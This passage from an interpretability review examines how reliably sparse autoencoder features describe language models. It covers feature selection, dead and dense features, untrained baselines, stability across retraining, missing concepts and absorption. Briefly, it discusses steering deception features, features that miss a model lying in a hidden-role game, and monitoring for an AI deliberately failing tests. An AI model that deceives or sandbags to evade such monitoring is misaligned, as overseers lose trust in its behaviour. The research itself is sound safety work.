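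Lu and colleagues found nearly the same main directions in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has had no chat training. They obtained these directions by having the base model read responses written by the chat model, so the comparison shows that the base model can distinguish the roles, but not that it would adopt them itself. Steering base models along the axis mainly promotes helpful human types, such as coaches. The assistant character therefore seems to be built partly from representations of helpful people that the model learned before chat training.

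Chat training may add something new to how the model represents the assistant. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations with the Jacobian lens. The lens finds a direction for each word based on how much that direction tends to make the model write the word later, and it doesn't use a dictionary. After chat training, but not before, the assistant's reactions appeared while the model was still reading the user's message. The trained model also seemed to monitor itself. For example, "damn" appeared in its activations when it failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have.

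In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache and their colleagues treat such results as preliminary signs of self-monitoring, which the base model seemed to lack. They also urge caution about comparisons with the human mind, because a language model has a different sense of self, no body and no lasting memory of its own past.

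### Claims of experience

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, used features to investigate whether a model's claims to be conscious are role-play. They told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focus and keep feeding its output back into its input. They then asked it to say, as honestly as possible, whether it was subjectively conscious. In each trial, they turned up or turned down two to four features labelled as deception or role-play.

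The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials with role-play features turned down, and in 16% with them turned up. Berg and colleagues argue that if the claims were role-play, they should have become more common when these features were turned up. Taken at face value, the result suggests that the model is role-playing when it denies having experiences.

They tried to rule out simpler explanations. The same steering produced no claims of experience when the model had written about Roman history, generated ideas about consciousness or received no preparation. It also had little effect on whether the model wrote violent, sexual or other content that its training discourages, so turning the features down didn't simply disable that training. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the model scored 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up.

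The TruthfulQA result is limited evidence that the features control honesty. Turning them up may have made the answers worse overall, and comparing the two scores doesn't show whether the model did better with the features turned down than with no steering. The labels are also doubtful because such features did poorly at controlling the same model's lying in the hidden-role game.

Even if the features do represent deception, the model's denials of consciousness could still be true. Developers often train models to deny being conscious. Marks and colleagues suggest that a model trained not to claim moral status might represent the assistant as a character who believes it has moral status but hides this. If denials of consciousness work the same way, turning down deception features would make the character "admit" to experiences, whether or not the model has any.

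Berg and colleagues themselves raise two further objections. The model may be imitating human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play, in which case role-play features would not detect it. Despite the controls, the steering may also partly undo the model's training to deny consciousness. They suggest testing base models, which have not had this training. They also say their evidence does not show that current models are conscious.

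It would also be useful to ask the steered model about claims known to be false, such as whether it has a body. If turning the features down also made it claim to have a body, the features would not be a guide to sincere self-reports. Researchers would also need to replicate the result in other models, because findings about self-knowledge don't always transfer. In a different experiment, Claude models could sometimes detect concepts that researchers had inserted into their activations, but *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports failing to reproduce this.

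### The character and the model

Marks and colleagues compare a language model to an author and the assistant to a character in the author's story. On this view, a feature for conscious robots could help the model predict what an AI character would say, just as the sadness feature helped it predict how John felt.

The features provide good evidence about how models represent the assistant character. Models represent it using concepts from stories, dialogues and explanatory text, and changing some of these features can make the assistant claim to be human, turn malicious or become helpful again. But a feature that affects what the assistant claims about itself doesn't show whether the claim is true of the model.

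It is also unclear whether the assistant character explains everything the model does. Marks and colleagues describe two opposing views. On one, the model merely simulates the assistant and has no aims of its own. On the other, it plays the assistant to pursue aims that the character doesn't share. A list of features active when someone asks "How do you feel?" can't show which view is right, because on both views the model has to represent the character to answer.

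## How a random sample of the dictionary compares with the showcased features

Researchers found nearly all the features described so far by searching for something in particular. These examples show that a dictionary can contain a feature for a bridge or for flattery, but not what a typical feature looks like. Researchers have also drawn random samples, mostly from dictionaries of small open models, and the features in these samples are much plainer.

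### How the famous features were chosen

When Templeton and colleagues searched for a concept, they filtered out features that also fired on unrelated prompts, which removed many ordinary ones, such as features that fire strongly on almost any image. The bridge feature ranked first for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge only after the researchers excluded features active on a picture of Taylor Swift. This is a sensible way to find a bridge feature, but the discarded features are also part of the dictionary. The researchers also hand-picked the four features they scored for specificity, and printed examples from the 20 texts that activated each feature most strongly, where the feature's name is most likely to fit.

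The paper's text and lists identify 83 features from the largest dictionary by number, 60 of which appear only in an appendix on features relevant to safety. The dictionary has about 12 million live features, so these are roughly one in 140,000. They are not a random sample, although a random sample of that size would be large enough to estimate roughly how many features are interpretable. The paper includes some mundane features, such as ones that fire on a particular position in a list regardless of the item.

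### The random checks on Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues also compared random features with random neurons. They had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 of each and predict, from the descriptions, how strongly each would activate on new text. On average, the predictions were significantly more accurate for features. Random features also scored higher than neurons on the 0-to-3 specificity scale. When the researchers read through 50 features and 50 neurons themselves, the neurons seemed much less interpretable and typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

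A further check tested whether the features simply matched individual neurons. For 82% of a random subset of features from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

These checks are good evidence that the dictionary improves on neurons. But neurons are an easy comparison. They tend to mix unrelated concepts, which is why researchers train dictionaries. The text also doesn't give the share of random features that had a clear meaning, and features could clearly beat neurons on average whether that share was 90% or only 50%.

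### Dead features

Nobody can check the meaning of a dead feature, and the larger dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet contain many:

| Dictionary | Entries | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million |
| 4M | 4.19 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary's 34 million entries include dead features. It has eight times as many entries as the middle dictionary but only about four times as many live features.

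Some of the features counted as dead may just fire rarely. Templeton and colleagues tested 10 million tokens, and a feature that fires on average once per 10 million tokens has a 37% chance (1/e) of not firing in a sample that size. They expected better training to reduce the number of dead features. Some recent dictionaries have almost none, although they are also much smaller.

### The steering comparison started from successes

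Templeton and colleagues compared features with simple probes only on concepts for which steering with a feature had already worked and one or two examples had been enough to find the feature. Features steered Claude 3 Sonnet better than the probes did in five out of seven cases. The team also couldn't tell what any of the probes represented from the texts that activated them most.

The selection guaranteed the features' score of seven out of seven, because it excluded concepts for which the feature had failed, including any where a probe might have worked. A fair test would fix the list of concepts first, count the failures of both methods, and give the probes more examples. The results still suggest that a dictionary is useful to someone who has only a couple of examples. With many labeled examples, the advantage may disappear or reverse, as it did when Che and Li compared single features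 with a trained probe for familiar names.

### What random features look like

*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) used an odd-one-out test to judge random features without relying on labels. A person sees five short texts with some words highlighted, four of which activate the same feature, and has to pick the one that doesn't. If the feature has a recognisable pattern, the person should be able to do this even when the pattern is hard to put into words.

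The researchers took the test themselves on 105 features from four layers of SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They picked the right text 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. On the strongest activations they were right 78% of the time. A third of the features had scores above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%, close to guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the researchers' scores but were usually a little lower.

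Labels are a stricter test because the pattern has to be put into words. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) had a Llama model label every feature in two dictionaries of about 32,000 entries for one layer of Pythia-160M. The Llama model then used each label to predict which of 200 texts activated the feature. Half of them did, so guessing would score 50%. The model averaged 72%, with a quarter of the labels scoring below 62% and a quarter above 80%.

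The best labels in this study describe things like percent signs after numbers, adverbs such as "often", definite articles in legal text, and abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The label "punctuation marks" was at the low end, scoring 49%. Other researchers have also noticed that many features fire on only one or a few tokens.

Small models may have fewer abstract concepts to find, so these proportions may not hold for Claude 3 Sonnet. Scores also depend on the model, the layer and the test. In a later study described below, random features of Gemma 2 2B averaged 90% on a similar labelling test. A claim that some percentage of features are interpretable therefore means little without details of the measurement.

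### Clean examples can hide missed texts

A feature whose examples all fit its name may still fail to activate on many similar texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a GPT-4.1 model 15 texts that activated a feature and asked it to write ten more like them. They measured how many of the new texts activated the feature. They didn't give the model the feature's name, so a badly worded name can't explain a low score.

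The main test used a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with about a million entries. Most features did well, but some with excellent labels did not. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

To check whether the new texts resembled the old ones, people rated them without knowing which had failed to activate their feature. They judged that 79% of the texts that hadn't activated the feature were indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had.

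Of the well-labelled features, 94% fired on more than half of the new texts. The researchers had started with 10,000 random features and kept only 2,061. They excluded features with fewer than 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens, along with many that no longer fired when the example was cut down to a short excerpt. The 94% therefore describes features that are fairly common and respond to short passages, and the figure for the other four-fifths is unknown.

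Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity in each of seven types of autoencoder. One known cause is that a broad feature can fail to fire on text where a more specific feature fires. If a dictionary has a feature for algebra, its mathematics feature may stay off when the text is about algebra. A larger dictionary can therefore have more precise features but also more features that fail to fire on text that fits their names.

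This test is lenient in one way, because the new texts imitate the feature's existing examples. A feature named "deception" could pass by activating on new stories about con artists, even if it did not activate when the model itself lied, as happened with features in the hidden-role game.

### Features that fire all the time

Dense features fire on a large share of tokens, often 10% to 50%. They are hard to interpret from their top-activating examples, and researchers have suspected that they are artifacts of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that dense features represent something real.

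Their main evidence is a retraining experiment on Gemma 2 2B. They removed all the directions covered by a dictionary's dense features from the activations, and a new dictionary trained on what was left had very few dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared as before. If the training method produced dense features regardless of the data, they should have reappeared in both cases.

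Many dense features also have identifiable functions. Some track how far the current token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others help regulate how confident the next prediction is. One feature in a late layer fires on 16% of tokens and promotes words that begin with R.

Another group of features seems to change meaning from text to text. In one passage, two opposite features tracked the switch between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer. In another, the same two features separated healthcare from a press conference. Steering with the most effective pairs moved the model's continuation towards whichever topic the feature had tracked in that passage. A language model judged 2% to 5% of the continuations unclear when comparing them with examples from the same passage, but 53% to 80% when the examples came from other passages. If this interpretation is right, such a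 feature has a clear function, but no fixed label could describe it.

The experiments are good evidence that dense features reflect the model's own activity. But these features are still not easy to name, and Sun and colleagues found some with no obvious effect. Their figures for one late layer imply that slightly under 1% of the dictionary's features are dense. Because dense features fire so often, though, they make up a far larger share of the features active on any given token.

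### What a sample of 100 features can show

Suppose a researcher draws 100 live features at random and judges 80 of them to have a clear meaning. The usual approximate 95% interval for the whole dictionary is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 0.80 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} \approx 0.80 \pm 0.08$$

so between 72% and 88% of the live features would be clear. The width of the interval depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the dictionary. A sample of 400 would halve it. For the largest dictionary of Claude 3 Sonnet, such a result would mean somewhere between 8.5 and 10.3 million clear features. As a share of all 33.6 million entries, including the dead ones, the estimate would be only 28%.

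The same sample is too small to show how common rare kinds of feature are. If none of the 100 concerns deception, the true share could still be as high as 3%, or about 350,000 features. Random sampling is also a poor way to find a particular feature, so targeted searches are necessary despite their bias.

The estimate so far counts every feature equally. An estimate of how much of the model's activity on an ordinary token is understandable should give more weight to features that fire often. Suppose 99 of the 100 features each fire on 0.5% of tokens, and the other is a dense feature that fires on 30%. Over 1,000 tokens, each of the 99 fires 5 times, and the dense feature accounts for 300 of the 795 total activations.

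If the dense feature is one of the 20 unclear ones, the 80 clear features account for 400 of the 795 activations, or 50%. If it is one of the 80 clear ones, they account for 695, or 87%. The unweighted result is 80% in both cases. A weighted estimate can therefore depend on a single feature, and its margin of error is much wider than the formula above gives. Weighting by strength as well as frequency could change the result further.

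### Dictionaries of untrained models

These estimates also assume that a feature's clear meaning is evidence that it reflects something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training dictionaries on randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced all the weights with random numbers, and in another they replaced all except the trained vectors for individual tokens. They then had a language model label 100 random features from each dictionary and scored the labels.

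In many settings, random and trained models had similar scores. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in the largest. But scores fell to about chance in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the test can detect a complete lack of structure.

A plausible explanation is that a random network still carries information about its input. If the word "river" always enters as the same vector, it leaves a recognisable trace in later layers even when the weights are random. A dictionary can learn a feature for that trace, and "the word river" would be an accurate label for it. The score is then correct, but the feature reflects the text rather than anything the model has learned.

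Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they became more abstract, while in random models most features kept responding to one token or a few. The researchers therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't prove a dictionary has found learned concepts, not that dictionaries fail to find them. They also cite a study of chess models in which dictionaries recovered much more structure from trained models than from random ones.

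The result matters little for the best showcased features, because a random network would be very unlikely to have a feature that fires on text about the Golden Gate Bridge in six scripts and on photographs of it. It matters more for claims about a whole dictionary, where features for single words may account for much of a good average score.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the dictionary instead. They first tested whether autoencoders can recover known features from artificial activations. Each activation had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance. However, three of them recovered only 7%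 to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

This test is harsh in one respect, because two random directions in a space of only 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.1 and so interfere with each other more than they would in a real model. The problem can still be solved, since TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions when all were equally common. The other three types recovered almost none in that case, despite explaining about 67% of the variance, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary has the right features.

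For real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B, the researchers compared ordinary dictionaries with three restricted versions:

- one whose feature directions stayed fixed at random values
- one whose directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points
- one whose encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature fires, stayed fixed at random values

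The second version came closest to an ordinary dictionary. Its average labelling score on a sample of 200 random features was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary dictionary, and it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%. It was at least as good at targeted edits, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still stating that Parisians speak French. Some of its features sound abstract, such as words for kindness and positive traits. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing current tests isn't enough to establish that a dictionary has learned meaningful features.

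However, a cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction leaves a lot of room for learning. Suppose a feature starts in direction **u**, unrelated to a concept's direction **c**. Training can move the feature to 0.8**u** + 0.6**c**, which satisfies the rule and has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. That is nearly 30 times the typical cosine between two random directions in Gemma 2 2B, which is about 0.02 because the model's activation vectors have 2,304 numbers. The encoder also remained free to learn, so this version is better described as a constrained dictionary than a random one.

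The versions with fully fixed parts explained only 58% to 60% of the variance and scored roughly 0.6 on the editing test, where ordinary dictionaries scored about 0.73. Fixing only the directions is also a weak test of interpretability, because a label describes when a feature fires, and the encoder that determines this was still trained.

The fixed encoder is the most informative comparison for labels. About 30% of its features had labels that scored above 0.7, although training could adjust only each feature's threshold and direction. Another test used a dictionary's single best feature to recognise a concept, such as a text's topic. The version with a fixed encoder was right 65% of the time, only 5 percentage points less than the ordinary dictionary. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept fairly well by chance, so there is good reason to test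 a feature on new data after choosing it, as recommended in the four questions at the start.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not as a verdict against the dictionaries themselves. Their results support this criticism better than they support the stronger claim that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones.

### Training the same dictionary twice

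If a dictionary listed the concepts a model uses, training a second dictionary on the same model should produce roughly the same list. In the study of Pythia mentioned earlier, Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of dictionaries on the same model and the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights.

An algorithm paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize total similarity. It ran once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared only if both runs chose the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

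By this standard, the two runs shared 42% of their features for Pythia-160M, using dictionaries of about 32,000 entries, and 30% for one layer of Llama 3 8B, using dictionaries of about 131,000. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features appeared in only one. The rarest features were the least likely to reappear. Features found in more runs had better labels on average, but some features without a counterpart were still clear. For example, the label of a feature for country names in Supreme Court citations scored 0.87, although the feature's closest available partner in the other run had almost nothing in common with it.

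The overlap between runs depends heavily on the method. Longer training increased it, and larger dictionaries reduced it. TopK dictionaries, which Paulo and Belrose mostly used, overlapped less than those trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used smaller dictionaries with ReLU and an L1 penalty, and found that more than 90% of features were shared. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries were trained the same way, which should make them more stable, but they are far larger than any in these experiments. Templeton and colleagues report no second run to compare them with.

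Two runs can produce dictionaries that overlap little but both describe the activations accurately. They may split the same broad concept differently, and strict one-to-one pairing would then count most of the resulting features as unshared. This probably explains only part of the low overlap, since the share of matched features hardly changed when Paulo and Belrose let several features match the same partner.

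They recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up a model's activity rather than as a complete list of its concepts. In practice, it matters whether a feature similar to a showcased one would appear if the dictionary were trained again. The bridge feature might well reappear, because its concept is clear and fairly common. Relying on a rare feature for monitoring is riskier, and a second training run would show whether that feature depends on the random starting weights.

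### What a fair report of a dictionary would include

Dictionary releases tend to report how well the dictionary reconstructs the model's activity. For example, He and colleagues evaluated their Qwen3 dictionaries by the variance explained and by how well the model still predicted text when it ran on the reconstructions. Allowing more active features barely changed the variance explained but generally preserved the model's predictions better. Both measures are therefore worth publishing, but neither measures whether the features have clear meanings.

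Clear meanings are also no substitute for a test of steering. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 dictionaries for three models and scored each dictionary on interpretability and steering. The rank correlation between the scores was 0.30. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two dictionaries was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if interpretability and steering were unrelated. The relationship disappeared when the researchers considered only the features that most changed the model's next-token predictions.

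The table lists what a reader would need to know about a dictionary, and what Templeton and colleagues published about theirs:

| Information | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|
| How the researchers chose the examples | targeted search; four scored features picked for clear meanings |
| Share of dead features | 2%, 35% and 65% |
| Share of dense features | none given |
| Quality of reconstruction | at least 65% of variance, with fewer than 300 features active per token |
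| Share of random features with a clear meaning | better than neurons on average; no share stated |
| The same score for an untrained model | none given |
| Sensitivity | a basic check of the bridge feature in several languages |
| Steering with features chosen in advance | none; the seven compared cases had already worked |
| Overlap with a second training run | none given |

Researchers should report the share of clear features along with the sample size, the scoring method and a version weighted by how often features fire. Most of the missing information would be easy to collect. Counting dense features requires only the activation records that researchers already have, and a few hundred random features would be enough for the interpretability and sensitivity scores. Training the largest dictionary again would take as much compute as the first run, but retraining the smallest one would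 show whether features such as those for code errors and flattery reappear.

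## Which concepts a dictionary lacks

To find which concepts a dictionary lacks, researchers have to start from concepts the model has learned and check whether the dictionary has a feature for each one. A random sample of features can't reveal the missing concepts because it only includes features that are in the dictionary.

### The completeness test

Templeton and colleagues ran such a check on Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a short prompt naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active on the last token. The model labeled each feature, and a person judged whether any label specifically named the concept, or part of it, as the main thing the feature responds to. A label about mid-20th-century physicists didn't count for Feynman, but the same label with "especially Richard Feynman" added just barely did.

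When asked, the model could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. But the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs, so the test found no feature for about 13 of them.

The true coverage may be somewhat higher, because the test misses any feature that has a poor label or ranks sixth or lower, as the important Lakers feature did on the Kobe Bryant prompt. Paulo and Belrose found that two training runs can share less than half of their features, so a second run might, by chance, cover a different set of boroughs.

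### The frequency rule

Templeton and colleagues checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had a feature, testing 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose concepts with a single, mostly unambiguous name and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the dictionary's training data. The count for "lead" was too high because the word has other meanings. Elements mentioned often almost always had a feature, and those mentioned rarely usually didn't.

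The threshold was similar in all four categories. A concept became more likely than not to have its own feature at a frequency slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live features}}$$

For the three dictionaries, this gives:

| Dictionary | Live features | Approximate threshold | Mentions per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1.03 million | once in 1 million tokens | 970 |
| 4M | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens | 370 |
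| 34M | 11.7 million | once in 12 million tokens | 85 |

By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, 85 times as many as the largest one has. If learning a concept takes a fixed number of examples, the training data would also have to grow 85-fold. Compute scales with the number of features times the amount of data, so it would rise about 7,000-fold. Templeton and colleagues think that they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and that finding them in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training the model did.

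They suggest that the rule may be connected to Zipf's law, by which the nth most common item in a collection is roughly n times rarer than the most common one. If a dictionary with N live features covered the N most common concepts, the rarest of them would have a frequency proportional to 1/N.

The rule is based on concepts whose occurrences can be counted with a text search. It is harder to apply to deception, since searching for the word "lie" would miss most lies.

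### Rare for the model or rare for the dictionary

The dictionaries' training text closely resembled the text Anthropic had trained the model on, so a concept that was rare in one was generally rare in the other. A feature could be missing because the dictionary was trained on too few examples of the concept, or because the model was trained on too few to develop a separate direction for it. A larger dictionary would help only in the first case.

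Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data in which every true feature had its own direction, and rare features were as strong as common ones when they occurred. The dictionaries still mostly missed the rare features, so rarity in a dictionary's training data can be enough to leave a concept without a feature. The Matryoshka design found slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common.

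A direct test on a language model would keep the model fixed and add text about a rare concept to the dictionary's training data. If a feature for that concept then appeared, the model must already have represented the concept in some form.

### Knowledge without a dedicated feature

A dictionary can lack a feature for a concept and still preserve the information about it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State. Neither feature is specific to the city, so the completeness test would count the city as missing, although the two features together identify it.

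Some concepts may not suit single features. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B represents temperatures, ages and days of the week along curves. Moving the activations gradually from Wednesday to Thursday changed the model's output smoothly. Dictionaries tended to cover such a curve with many overlapping features, each active on part of it, so someone looking for a single temperature feature may find only features for parts of the range.

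Dictionaries for image models have similar gaps. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a dictionary had no feature for birds with purple underparts, which appeared in few of the photographs. Groups of features matched the birds' attributes better than single features did. But the matching scores also rose with dictionary size in untrained dictionaries, so some of the matches are probably due to chance.

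### Feature absorption

A feature for a concept may not fire on some clear examples of it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this with first letters, which are easy to check. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short". A linear probe detects the S in "short", and the model can spell the word, so the information is in the activations.

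Feature 1085 fires on variants of the word "short" and carries the first-letter information there instead of feature 6510. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the value for feature 6510. But it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 does on other words, so it contributes about as much along the S direction as feature 6510 does on those words. Ablating feature 1085 greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter. When the researchers first removed the part of the feature that lies along the S direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

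Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and the sparsity penalty explains it. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1. Two separate features would incur an L1 penalty of 2λ on the word "short". A single feature that points halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The general S feature then has to stay off, or the reconstruction would include the "starts with S" direction twice. The same kind of reduction in penalty drives feature splitting, but here the broad feature remains in the dictionary and fails to fire on words such as "short".

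The researchers reproduced the effect with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four perfectly. They then made one feature, present in 5% of samples, occur only with another, present in 25%. The dictionary's entry for the more common feature did not fire when the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the common feature's occurrences.

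Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, so enlarging a dictionary to cover rarer concepts also tends to increase absorption. The measured rates are probably too low, because they counted a case only if the main features were completely off and one other feature clearly dominated.

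Their measurement also doesn't work in late layers, where the model has already moved the spelling information to another token. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for dictionaries, avoids this problem by comparing activations with the probe's direction instead of using ablation. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

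Because of absorption, a deception feature with convincing examples could stay off during insurance fraud if the dictionary has a separate feature for that.

### What this means for rare but important concepts

Many concepts that matter for safety are probably rare in ordinary text. Suppose descriptions of an AI system deliberately failing a test appear once in 100 million tokens. They would have to appear more than eight times as often to have an even chance of a dedicated feature in the largest dictionary of Claude 3 Sonnet. Failing to find such a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. If a feature exists but stays inactive, that is also weak evidence that the behaviour is absent.

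A broader feature, like the one for unsafe code, may still respond to a rare danger, but it will also fire on many harmless texts, so it detects that danger poorly.

### Dictionaries for narrow domains

Researchers can also make a rare concept more common in the dictionary's training data. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, started with about 9,200 tokens of physics text and a general dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2B. They searched a large web collection for passages similar to the physics text and continued training the dictionary on the 13.9 million tokens they found. Its features then promoted many more rare physics terms than the features of a dictionary trained further on the whole web collection. An experiment with toxic text gave similar results.

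They also tried a loss that gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples:

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

L<sub>i</sub> is the ordinary loss on example i, N is the number of examples, and t sets how much weight the highest losses get. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the ordinary average is 2, but with t = 10 the formula gives 2.93, close to the higher loss. Training with this loss made the features better at detecting rare concepts but less precise for controlling the model.

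When Muhamed and colleagues used a specialised dictionary in SHIFT, the method for removing gender from a profession classifier, accuracy on the worst group rose by 12.5%. This is only indirect evidence about rare concepts, because gender is common in ordinary text. They also used balanced data to choose how many features to remove, but SHIFT is meant for cases where such data is unavailable.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These dictionaries explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than Google DeepMind's general dictionaries. They include features for infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and hair cells in the ear. The examples from a general dictionary include features for "often", "get" and the articles "a" and "an".

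Since the models were the same, the gain suggests that the models represented medical information that the general dictionaries had missed. The lists of examples are weaker evidence, because they show selected features and don't establish that the general dictionary lacked a feature for mononucleosis. Some features in the medical dictionary are also superficial, such as one that fires on "prolapse" whether the text is about a heart valve or the uterus.

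### Dictionaries trained on conversations

Some behaviours of chat models, such as refusing a request, are uncommon in web text. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Connor Kissane and others in which dictionaries trained on pretraining text lacked features for refusal, while dictionaries trained on chats had them. But the refusal feature that He and colleagues used for steering came from a dictionary trained only on educational web pages, so web text may be enough to produce features for some chat behaviours.

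Training a dictionary on more relevant data also doesn't guarantee a good detector. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks. Linear probes on the model's activations were nearly perfect, even on new kinds of jailbreak. The best single dictionary feature couldn't fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probes on new jailbreaks. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half of the gap, so a shortage of chat data explains at most part of the problem.

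### The part that no feature explains

The reconstruction error was up to 35% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the errors reported for other dictionaries are far lower. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that a low error can be misleading. In some models, a few extremely large values put almost all of the variance along one direction. A dictionary can then have a low overall error by reconstructing that direction almost perfectly, even if it reconstructs everything else poorly.

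Dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Only about 11 of every 10,000 units of variance lie outside that direction, so missing a third of them adds less than 4 units of error. Across the models tested, ordinary dictionaries left 12% to 33% of this variance unexplained. Removing the dominant direction before training reduced the error by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models.

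Part of a dictionary's reconstruction error probably comes from features it hasn't learned. If it lacks a feature for a concept, the error will contain that concept's direction whenever the concept is present, and a linear function of the original activations should be able to predict that part of the error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested this on public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. About half of the error was linearly predictable, though the share ranged from 15% to 72%. The size of the error was even more predictable, and larger dictionaries mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

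In the middle layers, the rest of the error stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, provided that the number of active features per token didn't change. Larger dictionaries may therefore never capture it. When Engels and colleagues trained new dictionaries on this part alone, the reconstructions were worse and the features harder to interpret than when they trained on the predictable part. The remaining error could include concepts that lie along curves, though nobody has established what it contains. O'Neill and colleagues found that their medical dictionaries left a smaller error and that less of it was linearly predictable, which would be expected if those dictionaries had learned many of the missing features.

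The unexplained part also affects what the model writes. Engels and colleagues found that both kinds of error made the model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to their size. O'Neill and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment that replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature dictionary. GPT-4's predictions were then only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of the compute. The steering experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet avoided this damage by adding the error back, so the steered model still relied partly on activity that no feature describes.
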